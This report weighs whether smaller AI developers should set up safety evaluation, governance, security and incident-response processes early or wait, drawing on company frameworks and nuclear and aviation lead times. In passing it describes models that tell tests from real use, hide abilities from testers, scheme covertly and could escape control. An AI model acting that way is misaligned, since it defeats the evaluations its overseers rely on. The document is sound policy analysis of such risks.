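# Should AI firms build safety processes before their models require them?

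## What a safety process is and which AI firms the question concerns

General-purpose AI models write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out multi-step tasks. A handful of companies train the most capable ones, called frontier models. Other companies, called sub-frontier developers, train general-purpose models less capable than the best available at the time.

Governments and researchers fear that very capable models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape human control. A safety process is the standing staff, routines and authority a firm uses to find and reduce such severe risks. The leading developers began to publish plans for these processes in 2023. People disagree about whether sub-frontier developers, whose models are less capable than the leading ones and may not yet require a safety process, should build one now.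 The answer depends a good deal on what the process includes and what "require" means.

### The four parts of a safety process

An evaluation team tests the firm's models for dangerous abilities. A governance body decides what to do about the results, security staff keep people from stealing or tampering with the models, and incident responders act when something goes wrong. The firms' policies give a fair idea of what these people do, or at least of what the firms expect them to do.

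Most of an evaluation team's work is routine measurement. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists six general abilities to track, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. Microsoft tests for them during pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from masses of data), after pre-training, after post-training (the later refinement of the model's behavior) and before release, and it repeats the tests at least every six months. On a typical day, an evaluator takes a new copy of a partly trained model, runs benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and compares the scores with the previous batch. Microsoft accepts a benchmark only if the best models typically score under 70% on it, so someone has to keep finding harder ones as models improve. When a model reaches frontier-level scores, the team retrains it on the worrying task, connects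 it to useful tools and tries better prompts. This work, called capability elicitation, is needed because a weaker test would understate what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

The governance body reads the evaluators' reports and decides whether a model may be released. Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, any result above a danger threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the plan for safeguards and make a go/no-go decision. On most days the body has no release decision to make and does routine work, such as settling whether a retrained version counts as a new model, checking that a promised fix has been made, or hearing an employee's complaint. The body needs the power to delay a release even when the rest of the firm wants to keep to the schedule.

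Security staff guard above all the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Amazon requires its employees to log in again with a hardware token at least once a day, requires a second person for the more sensitive operations, and watches for unusual patterns of access. A security engineer there might shorten the list of people who can reach a model or ask a colleague about an odd download. Much of this is ordinary corporate security, and Amazon presents its protection of frontier models as an extension of the security it already has everywhere, which a start-up lacks.

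In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, lists the sources of the warnings that incident responders sort: automated alerts, internal tests, employees, users, and public posts on the social network X. In a serious case, xAI says it may cut off the accounts involved, shut the system down until it has a narrower remedy, and hold a post-mortem, but it doesn't commit to any of these steps. It makes firmer promises to investigate and to send the authorities a report where the law requires one.

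### Safety frameworks, thresholds and evaluations

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for and respond to severe risks from its models. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the firm must strengthen its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the usual design as an "if-then" structure with two thresholds. The first, an enabling threshold, marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. The second, for acceptable deployment or training, determines whether the firm may proceed once the safeguards are in place.

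Most thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. A model reaches Amazon's threshold for biological and similar weapons if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction, beyond what public sources and tools offer, that would let a non-expert reliably make and use such a weapon. Microsoft rates each danger as low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, "low" covers software tasks that take a person under an hour, "high" covers tasks that take a person several days, and "critical" means the model can do all of AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost. A model rated high or critical cannot be released until safeguards lower the rating to medium or below.

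Firms run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Amazon names three kinds: automated benchmarks, "red teaming" (in which experts attack the model or try to misuse it) and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Microsoft first screens models less directly, by measuring general abilities and treating high scores as an early warning. Microsoft says that this currently gives the most useful signal and that it intends to move to direct tests as they improve.

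The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability before release. An "if-then" rule that relies on such a test would then fail to trigger the safeguards it requires.

### The firms

Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had done so. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published partial frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest comparison of the frameworks.

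Four of the twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The question of whether to build early or late mainly concerns the other eight: Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA (better known for its chips), Cohere (which sells models to businesses), G42 (an Emirati group), Naver (a South Korean internet company) and Magic (a start-up that builds coding models). Not all eight would call themselves sub-frontier developers. xAI calls its Grok models frontier models, and it is included here more because its framework is thin than because its models clearly lag. METR looked for nine elements, and the table shows the five on which the eight firms differed most as of December 2025.

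| Firm | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Full capability elicitation | Set timing of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G42 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Magic | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| xAI | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Naver | no | yes | no | no | yes |
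| NVIDIA | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Cohere | no | no | no | no | no |

A "yes" shows that an element is present, but not how well the firm carries it out. By this count, Microsoft and G42 have every element that the leaders have. Cohere's policy covers harms that a business customer could soon encounter, such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, while most other frameworks focus on catastrophic risks.

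At least two of the eight have since rewritten their frameworks. Microsoft's February 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, but does not yet set thresholds for either. The stakes for Microsoft have also grown, as it has developed seven models in-house, which Suleyman (2026) announced in June in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. On the last day of 2025, xAI (2025) replaced its policy with one written to comply with California law. That policy still promised "quantitative thresholds", but in June 2026 xAI replaced it with one that borrows much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new policy commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year, but it contains no numerical thresholds and only a few lines on governance. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) dropped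 xAI from fourth place to seventh.

### Three meanings of "required"

When people argue over whether a firm's models "require" a safety process, they may mean required by law, by the firm's own threshold, or by the risk itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and regularly send the state a risk assessment. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires them to publish summaries of their assessments, and of how far outside evaluators took part, when they deploy a new frontier model. The legal definition of "large" excludes many smaller developers. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's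 Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. The European code goes a little further in one respect by requiring signatories to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including NVIDIA and xAI, signed a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits in September 2026. Such a promise has no legal force, so it is closer to a firm's own policy than to law.

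A firm's own threshold is a requirement that the firm writes for itself, and its wording affects which models cross it. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Amazon measures it against whatever else is publicly available, and Microsoft takes into account the models that anyone can already download. If a sub-frontier developer releases a model that matches what its rivals released last year, that model may be well past a threshold based on 2021 tools, yet add almost nothing to what is available today. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful firm if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that a moving one invites "risk creep". Firms also revise their wording. Meta's earlier framework applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which a model from a firm behind the leaders would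 hardly ever do. Its renamed successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changes the wording to "substantially contribute".

A model's actual risk is the harm it makes more likely, whether or not anyone has measured that harm or written a rule about it. That risk depends on who can access the model and what they can do with it.

A firm can have reached one of these points but not another. California may require a framework and regular reports from a large company even if its models have crossed none of the company's own thresholds. OpenAI covers its regulatory duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and the practices that go beyond them in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon (Bengio,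 Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*), although nobody had shown that this risk was real.

People worry more about the opposite case, in which a small firm outside the law's scope, with no thresholds of its own, may release a model's weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from such models. Open-weight models can also cause harm without being the most capable in the world. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

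### The two positions and the evidence

Those who favor building early argue that sub-frontier developers should start before their models require a safety process, because all four parts of one take years to mature. Evaluators have to learn which tests to trust, governance bodies have to gain the standing to refuse a release, and responders have to practice. A firm that starts when its model crosses a threshold will have staff and documents when it needs them, but not a working process.

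Those who favor waiting argue that a safety process with no real hazards to address becomes paperwork. Staff write assessments that nobody uses, routines become fixed around the wrong dangers, and the process takes money and attention from better uses, which may include safety work on the products the firm sells. They think a sub-frontier developer should monitor its models lightly and build the rest of the process when monitoring gives it reason to. Microsoft does something similar internally. Its framework deliberately imposes no requirements on the company's less capable models and leaves them to its general AI governance program.

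The Frontier Model Forum claims that the "if-then" design avoids both premature investment in safeguards and delay. That would settle the matter if a firm could put safeguards and the staff behind them in place as soon as a model reached the threshold requiring them, but how long that takes is disputed. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

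No experiment has settled which of the two positions is right. Only about a dozen firms have frameworks, and they differ in size, wealth, ambition and when they started. The oldest framework dates from September 2023, and firms keep rewriting theirs; METR's *Published company policies* shows five versions of Anthropic's since February 2026. A good process would prevent a catastrophe, so if none happens, researchers can't tell whether the process worked or the firm was lucky. No firm would let a researcher randomly assign it to build a safety process now or in three years.

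The evidence is therefore indirect. It includes theory of how organizations learn and decay, and official estimates of how long safety-critical industries take to set up a safety organization. Researchers in other industries have run trials and matched comparisons of safety programs and followed organizations over decades, and accident investigators have described safety systems that existed only on paper. The evidence from AI itself consists of developers' own accounts, outsiders' scorecards of those developers, and a few programs whose obligations grow in stages.

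Evidence from outside AI applies only partly to AI firms, and the Frontier Model Forum's list of what makes AI different helps to judge how far. A nuclear plant has one clear use and a history of component failures from which engineers can calculate probabilities, whereas a general-purpose model has very many uses and almost no such history. Much of the worry about AI concerns deliberate misuse, while aviation safety mostly concerns accidents. These differences weaken any conclusion about which tests or safeguards a firm should adopt. They matter less for conclusions about how long a group takes to become good at refusing, checking and responding, though a firm whose product changes every few months may find even that harder than an airline does.

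## The arguments for building early and for waiting

The arguments for building early and for waiting rest on premises that can each be tested against evidence. Both sides also draw on older theories of how organizations behave, which were developed with manufacturers, hospitals and research laboratories in mind.

### The case for building early

The argument has four premises:

- A safety process takes a long time to work reliably after a firm decides to build it.
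- Nobody can say in advance when the firm's models will need one.
- Habits that a firm forms in its first years are hard to change later.
- A firm can use what others have learned about safety only if it already knows something about the subject.

Long lead times and uncertainty about when models will require safety processes would be enough to support building them early. The premises about habits and prior knowledge strengthen the argument because they imply that a firm that starts late will need more time to build them.

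Nuclear and aviation authorities publish estimates of the lead time in their industries. Sociologists attribute the high failure rate of young organizations partly to how much their members still have to learn: their new roles, how to coordinate them, and how to deal with outsiders who don't yet trust the organization. A new safety team inside an AI firm has to learn much the same things and earn the trust of colleagues whose releases it may delay.

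How soon firms need safety processes depends partly on how fast AI advances. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates dramatically. A sub-frontier developer also may not stay behind the leaders for long. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported spending $5.576 million to train its V3 model and claimed that V3 beat leading American models on several benchmarks. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its o1 model, DeepSeek released R1 and claimed comparable performance.

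Other industries also faced uncertain timing, but they could learn from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that AI firms can count on learning this way, since some harms could be irreversible or global and a capable model might hide its abilities from testers. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a more cautious version of this argument about loss of control. If progress is extremely rapid and models often only appear to share their developers' goals, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to build the capacity to evaluate and govern them. This conclusion depends on both conditions, and the report calls the probability of loss of control particularly contested.

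The premise about habits comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. According to Talking About Organizations Podcast's *Social Structure & Organizations*, he argued in a 1965 chapter that social conditions leave an imprint on new organizations and that their initial forms often persist despite efforts to change them. Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) similarly argued, according to AcaWiki's *Building the iron cage*, that the conditions under which a firm starts continue to shape it.

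If a firm's early practices persist, as the idea of imprinting suggests, researchers who have spent five years releasing models whenever they liked won't easily accept a committee that can stop them. But early mistakes would persist too, and a firm that builds its process around the wrong dangers would struggle to change it. Imprinting is therefore a good reason to decide early who may stop a release, since a firm will need that authority whatever the danger turns out to be. The right tests depend on the danger, so imprinting is a poor reason to choose them early.

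The premise about prior knowledge has more theory behind it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They start from research on individual learning, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students new to programming.

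Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' knowledge. A single expert who follows the outside literature isn't enough, because colleagues have to understand what the expert reports. A firm also can't simply buy this capacity by hiring people or paying consultants. Some of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself, such as its procedures, its particular needs and who knows what, and newcomers learn it only by working there. They cite a study that found considerable delays before new technical staff became fully integrated.

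In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". Without expertise, the firm doesn't notice the signals that would change its mind about a technology, so it keeps not investing. When it does notice, it has less to build on, and the same level of skill costs more than it would have earlier. Cohen and Levinthal note the irony that a firm must already have some absorptive capacity to value it properly.

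The plan to monitor lightly and build safety processes when the results justify it depends on having someone who can judge those results. A firm with no experienced evaluators could run a public benchmark, see a high score in virology and not know whether it matters.

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about commercial innovation, however, and tested their theory on research and development spending. Nobody has tested it on safety teams. The theory also holds that a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity when the firm can absorb outside knowledge without special expertise. If METR or a government institute packaged dangerous-capability evaluations so that any competent engineer could run and interpret them, a firm that started late would lose much less. Even where the theory fully applies, early on a firm needs only some people who understand the subject. A few good evaluators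 might be enough, which is a much smaller commitment than all four parts of a safety process.

### The case for waiting

The case for waiting has three premises:

- A safety process costs a small firm more, relative to its size, than it costs a large one.
- A firm can design better safeguards once it knows what the danger looks like.
- A process with no real hazards to work on drifts away from the firm's actual work and becomes paperwork.

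It is hard to find a small developer that has publicly argued for waiting. This is unsurprising, since a firm has little to gain from announcing that it will postpone safety work. Some of the companies that made promises in Seoul never published a framework, but that doesn't show why they didn't. Microsoft's exemption for its own less capable models and Cohere's decision to concentrate on harms its customers could soon meet are both consistent with waiting, but neither company defends waiting as a rule for the industry. The premises of the argument for waiting therefore have to come from people who were mostly arguing for something else.

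*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its argument rests partly on the premise that the requirement would affect only a few companies, which are rich enough to bear the cost. That reasoning doesn't apply to a small firm. Much of the cost is also fixed, because a set of biology evaluations takes about as much work to build for a start-up as for Amazon. Bengio and colleagues add that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, and that a delay for extra testing can lose a firm market share. Both effects may be worse for a firm that already trails the leaders.

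Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the clearest statement of the premise about learning. It separates risks that researchers should work on now from those they can defer until they have better evidence. Deferral makes sense for some risks because "mitigations are much easier to design when it is known how capabilities will arise", and because the evidence may show that the worry was unfounded. DeepMind also notes that capabilities don't usually make large sudden jumps if the inputs to training grow continuously, which gives some hope of seeing a danger coming.

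They don't extend this to severe harms, though, for which they reject observing first and mitigating afterwards. Severe harms are the reason for having a safety process at all, so the best available argument for learning first comes from people who think it fails in the case that matters most here. The argument still applies to the details of the process, but not to whether a firm should have one.

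Those details do go out of date. When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, its most advanced public model was GPT-4. Pistillo observes that later models showed dangerous abilities that the framework did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. He also accepts that developers can't yet write safety cases for models much more advanced than today's. A firm that wrote a safety case three years early would probably have to discard it.

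### How a process becomes paperwork

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how a process can exist mostly on paper without anyone setting out to deceive. They argue that organizations adopt much of their formal structure, meaning their offices, positions, programs and stated goals, because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as the proper way to do things. They say adopting it brings legitimacy and resources and improves an organization's chances of survival, whether or not it helps with the daily work, which the usual theory said it existed to coordinate.

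Safety is one of Meyer and Rowan's examples. As people came to worry about safety and pollution, and professions and programs grew up around those worries, organizations added the programs to their formal structure. Meyer and Rowan note that this takes little effort once the parts are ready-made. But the rules that earn legitimacy often conflict with efficiency. To satisfy both, organizations leave a gap between their formal structure and their actual work, and they avoid inspecting the gap too closely. Sociologists call this decoupling.

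Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished the gap between policy and practice from the gap between practice and its intended result. In the second case, staff do everything the policy requires, but it achieves nothing. This would happen at an AI firm that ran careful biology tests every quarter on a model too weak to help anyone cause biological harm. Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), argued that organizations reshape their work to make it easy to audit, so that checking can turn into a ritual.

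Much of this fits AI firms well. Governments and the public now expect frameworks, a trade association publishes a list of their components, and a small firm could put one together in a few weeks. But Meyer and Rowan's mechanism depends on outside pressure, not on whether the firm starts early or late. A firm that rushes to build a process because a law is about to apply to it has more reason to build it for show than a firm that starts voluntarily and unobserved. Decoupling is an argument for waiting only if real hazards help prevent it, by showing staff when a procedure isn't working. That is plausible, and accident inquiries can test it. If firms with many real hazards also end up with safety processes that exist only on paper, waiting for hazards won't prevent the problem.

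Another argument for waiting comes from work on the "competency trap", which Cohen and Levinthal cite in a footnote. An organization that does well enough with an inferior procedure keeps gaining experience with it, and so never gets good enough at the better one to make switching worthwhile. A firm that spends two years perfecting multiple-choice tests might find it hard to give them up.

### The evidence dilemma

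Governments face the same choice on a larger scale, known as the evidence dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared at the request of the state's governor, quotes the warning in the first *International AI Safety Report* that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could even make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly.

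In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the risk of acting early more harshly, saying that measures may be "ineffective or even harmful". For a firm, early measures are harmful when the mistakes in them persist, as imprinting predicts.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that demanding evidence can be a way of stalling. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which industries called for evidence-based policy to delay regulation. They think the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence by helping people identify and study the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends policies that add to the evidence available for later decisions.

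The answer applies even more strongly to developers than to governments. A government can wait while scientists elsewhere do the research. A developer is usually the only one with full access to its unreleased model, and if it doesn't test the model, nobody will. So a firm that wants to learn before it builds needs evaluators to learn. The dispute over whether to build early or wait is therefore mostly about the other three parts of the process.

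### A simple model of when to start

The following illustrative model was made for this report, and its numbers are invented. It expresses the arguments above as quantities that evidence could help estimate. Time is measured in months from today.

- *s* is the month in which the firm starts to build.
- *L* is the lead time, so the process works from month *s + L*.
- *T* is the month in which the firm's models come to need the process. Nobody knows it in advance.
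- *c* is the monthly cost of building and running the process.
- *D* is the monthly cost of needing the process and not having it.
- *H* is the horizon, the last month that the firm plans for.

The firm pays *c* in every month from the start to the horizon. It also pays *D* in every month between the arrival of the need and the day the process works. If the process is ready before the need arrives, there are no such months. The expected total is:

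Total cost = *c*(*H* − *s*) + *D* · E[max(0, *s* + *L* − *T*)]

The E stands for the average over all the dates on which the need might arrive.

Now suppose the firm puts off the start by one month. It saves *c*. The process will also be ready one month later, which costs an extra *D*, but only if the need has arrived by then. The chance of that is P(*T* < *s* + *L*). The delay therefore pays as long as *c* is greater than *D* times that chance. Since the chance grows as *s* moves later, there is a single best moment to start, which comes when

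P(*T* < *s* + *L*) = *c*/*D*

If the chance is already above *c*/*D*, the firm should start today. The rule doesn't depend on the horizon, because the horizon doesn't change what the firm gains or loses by waiting a month.

Some early work won't fit the danger that eventually appears. If a share *q* of it is useful, a process built early prevents only *qD* of the monthly loss, and the threshold for building early rises to *c*/(*qD*).

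Suppose a firm would spend $0.5 million a month on its process and lose $10 million for each month it needed the process and lacked it. The process takes 18 months to build, and the need is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 60 months. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance that the need arrives within those 18 months is above 0.5/10, or 5%. That chance is 18/60, or 30%, so the firm should start now.

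The firm should still start now even if much of the early work is wasted. The bar stays below 30%, and starting now is worthwhile, as long as *q*, the share of early work that proves useful, is above one sixth. If *q* is 0.1, the bar is 50%. The chance of being caught unready reaches 50% when *s* + *L* is 30 months, so the firm should wait 12 months and then start.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

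| Assumption | Bar | Chance that the need arrives within the lead time | Best time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 30% | now |
| Lead time is 2 months | 5% | 3.3% | in 1 month |
| Process costs $2 million a month | 20% | 30% | now |
| Being unready costs $1 million a month | 50% | 30% | in 12 months |
| A tenth of early work fits | 50% | 30% | in 12 months |
| Need may arrive at any time in 10 years | 5% | 15% | now |
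| Even odds that the need never arrives | 5% | 15% | now |

The choice between building early and waiting stays the same if the period in which the need could arise doubles, if there is a 50% chance that it never arises, or if the running cost quadruples. It changes when the lead time is very short, when being unready has only minor consequences, or when little of the early work fits the eventual need.

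Starting too late can also cost a firm much more than starting too early. If all the early work is useful, the average cost over 60 months is $57 million for starting now and $99 million for starting in a year. If only a tenth is useful, waiting the year saves just $1.2 million. If none is useful, starting a year too soon wastes only that year's running cost, $6 million. A firm that can't tell which case it is in should therefore lean toward starting now.

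Someone who favors waiting can fairly object that the model leaves out the worst result of starting early, an early process so entrenched that it makes the later one worse. The loss can then exceed what the firm spent. The model also ignores other uses for the money, such as safety work on products the firm already sells. The $6 million a start-up might spend is more than DeepSeek's reported cost of training V3, though that figure excludes earlier research.

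In the model, the firm also chooses its start date today and sticks to it, while those who favor waiting propose to watch and react. The model can be extended to include a firm that spends nothing until it sees the need coming, and only then starts to build. With no notice, the average cost is about $195 million, counting any unready months that run past the horizon. With 12 months' notice it is about $92 million, still more than the $57 million for starting now. Watching costs less than starting now only if the firm gets about 17 months' notice, which is nearly the whole lead time, and this comparison excludes the cost of monitoring.

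A sub-frontier developer has one source of warning that the leaders lack, because it can see which thresholds their models cross and expect its own to follow. The four months between o1 and DeepSeek's R1 suggest that this warning can be short, although that is a single case and rests on DeepSeek's own claims. To lengthen the warning, Pistillo wants the industry to agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. He concedes that experts may not agree on the list, and that a standard from the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years, though he thinks the firms could agree on a first version sooner.

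### Where the dispute lies

With the cost and the date of the need mattering less, the dispute is mainly about *L*, *D* and *q*.

In the example, waiting is better only if the lead time is under three months. Official timetables from nuclear power and aviation provide evidence about lead times, as do AI developers' own accounts of how long their safeguards took. A public deadline might shorten the lead time, if the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky is right that published commitments put pressure on firms to act. How well organizations retain what they have learned affects *c*, because a team that forgets what it doesn't practice has to keep practicing until the need arrives.

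*D* depends on what an unready firm does. If it holds back its model until the process works, it bears the cost itself in lost sales. If it releases the model anyway, most of the harm falls on other people. Bengio and colleagues point out that firms have too little incentive to prevent harm to third parties. The law does little to correct this. Stelling and colleagues report that a large developer in California faces a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and most small firms fall outside that law. A firm that counts only its own losses can therefore honestly conclude that it should wait, even though the public would be better off if it started now. The public's *D* may be especially large when a firm releases its weights for anyone to download, since the firm can't withdraw the model once the process is ready.

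*D* should also count only the harm that a working process would prevent. Trials and matched comparisons of safety programs in other industries test whether such programs prevent any harm. If they don't, starting one isn't justified, either early or late.

The evidence on *q* will come from accident inquiries, from fieldwork on procedures that accumulate without improving safety, and from developers who have rewritten their frameworks and can say which parts they kept. *q* is unlikely to be the same for every part of the process. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from established practice in other industries, while the analysis of AI risks may need methods that people are still developing. Authority to stop a release, secure storage of model weights and a practiced incident team would be useful against almost any danger, so their *q* is probably high. It is much lower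 for particular tests, numerical thresholds and safety cases for models that don't exist yet. A firm could apply the rule to each part separately and build the parts at different times, roughly as staged programs do.

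## How long safety organizations take to build

Officials in other industries estimate lead times so that countries know when to start hiring nuclear inspectors and airlines know when their safety systems are due. Their estimates range from one year to well over ten. In the worked example above, waiting was better only when the lead time was under three months, so even the shortest of these estimates would favor starting now. But the estimates come from plans and deadlines rather than measurements, and some of the years counted have little to do with safety.

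### Nuclear power

The longest estimates come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards for nuclear safety. It publishes two guides for countries that have never run a nuclear power plant. *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* (SSG-16, 2020) lists 197 actions for governments, regulators and operators. It estimates that a country generally needs 10 to 15 years "under optimum conditions" between first considering nuclear power and operating a plant. *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024) covers 19 issues, from nuclear law to the electrical grid, and gives an estimate of at least 10 to 15 years.

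Both guides divide this time into three phases, and the safety guide gives an average length for each. In Phase 1, which takes one to three years, a government studies whether it wants nuclear power. Phase 2 starts once the government decides to go ahead, and takes three to seven years. The government sets up a regulator and an operator, the company that will run the plant, and both prepare for the choice of a design. In Phase 3, which takes seven to ten years, the operator signs a contract, has the plant built and gets ready to run it. These averages add up to between 11 and 20 years, so the agency expects 10 to 15 years when nearly everything goes well.

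Each phase ends in a milestone, which the country reaches when its institutions can do certain things, however long that takes.

| Milestone | The regulator | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ready to decide on nuclear power | Need not exist yet; the government has picked its future senior managers, who have started to learn the subject | Need not exist yet; a core group starts to plan |
| 2. Ready to invite bids for a plant | Has legal authority and enough staff to license a site, judge a design, oversee construction and enforce its rules, with outside help | Can write safety requirements into a contract, compare the safety of rival bids and manage the project |
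| 3. Ready to operate the plant | Has licensed and inspected the plant, and can oversee its operation | Holds a license and has the trained staff to run the plant safely |

Much of the 10 to 15 years is spent on the plant rather than the institutions. An IAEA engineering official quoted by Power Technology says construction alone, from first concrete to grid connection, can take less than five years but may take longer. Governments also spend years surveying sites, arranging finance and strengthening the grid, and AI firms have no equivalent of most of this work.

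Phase 2 is the closest measure in the guides of how long a safety organization takes to build. The government appoints the regulator's senior managers at the start of the phase, and the regulator must be able to judge a reactor design by the end. The phase's length, three to seven years, is only a rough estimate of the time needed. It could be an overestimate because the phase also includes work on sites and finance, or an underestimate because the regulator may still rely heavily on consultants when the phase ends.

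Staff continue learning while the plant is being built. The agency wants the operator to hire its control room staff and begin training them before construction is half complete, and to have a full simulator running at least 18 months before fuel is loaded. Since construction takes years anyway, nobody has much reason to train people faster. The guides therefore don't show how quickly a country could build a competent regulator if it had no plant to wait for.

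Small modular reactors are faster to build because manufacturers partly assemble them in factories. The IAEA expects a country that chooses one to need less time overall, but it expects almost as much of the country's institutions. It warns that the regulator and operator may have to learn faster to keep up. Seth Kofi Debrah of the Ghana Atomic Energy Commission told Picot, in *Navigating Nuclear Development*, that a country needs the laws, the regulations and an operator whatever the reactor's size. AI firms can build even faster, training a new model in months, so the people who have to judge it may well be the slowest part of the project.

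Few finished cases are available to compare with the estimate. The IAEA counts two newcomer countries that developed their programs with its approach and have started their first reactors. World Nuclear News' *IAEA updates SMR guidance for newcomer countries* gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which connected its first unit to the grid in 2020. The country had published its nuclear policy about 12 years earlier, in 2008, and had a great deal of money to spend on foreign expertise. Ghana's 15-year roadmap, which aims for a plant by 2030, is only a plan.

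### Aviation

Airlines and other aviation firms run safety management systems, which are organization-wide routines for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. In the third edition of its *Safety Management Manual* (2013), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, advised firms to introduce these systems in four phases of roughly 12, 12, 18 and 18 months, or five years in all. A firm spends the first year choosing an accountable executive, finding out what it lacks and writing a plan. In the second phase, it settles its safety policy, its staff's responsibilities and its emergency plan. It sets up hazard reporting and formal risk assessment only in the third phase, then extends them to minor events and audits the results in the fourth. ICAO called these lengths approximate and said they depend on the firm's size and complexity.

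The previous edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2009) also had four phases, and it put learning from past events before the search for future hazards. A sub-frontier developer with almost no incidents would have little to work on at that stage, which is a point in favor of waiting. According to ICAO's *Summary of Changes*, the fourth edition cut the manual from 249 pages to 150 and moved its examples and tools to a website, partly so that each firm could fit its safety system to its own size.

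National regulators set legal deadlines shorter than ICAO's five years. In April 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended its requirement for a safety management system from airlines, which have been under it since 2018, to smaller firms. The FAA (2024) gave charter airlines, commuter airlines, air tour operators and certain aircraft manufacturers one to three years to comply, depending on the kind of operation. Charter and air tour operators got the full three years, according to Carey's *FAA Extends Timeline For SMS Compliance*.

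NATA's *Member Update* (2024), from a trade association of aviation businesses, says charter operators have until 28 May 2027 to send the FAA a declaration that they comply. Using this deadline to measure lead time favors the case for waiting, because a firm can truthfully declare that it has a system before the system works reliably. The deadline is still months away, so nobody knows yet how many operators will need the full three years. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reported strong support for the rule, along with warnings from safety advisers about how much preparation it would take.

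The FAA waived requirements that made no sense for operators whose only pilot also carries out every safety function, but it still required those operators to have a safety management system. The National Business Aviation Association, another trade group, had argued that a system works only if it suits the size and complexity of the operation, and its *Key Provisions in FAA’s New SMS Rule Reflect Association Priorities* (2024) welcomed the result. Similarly, an AI start-up with ten employees might not need a separate governance committee, but it would still need someone other than the head of product who can stop a release.

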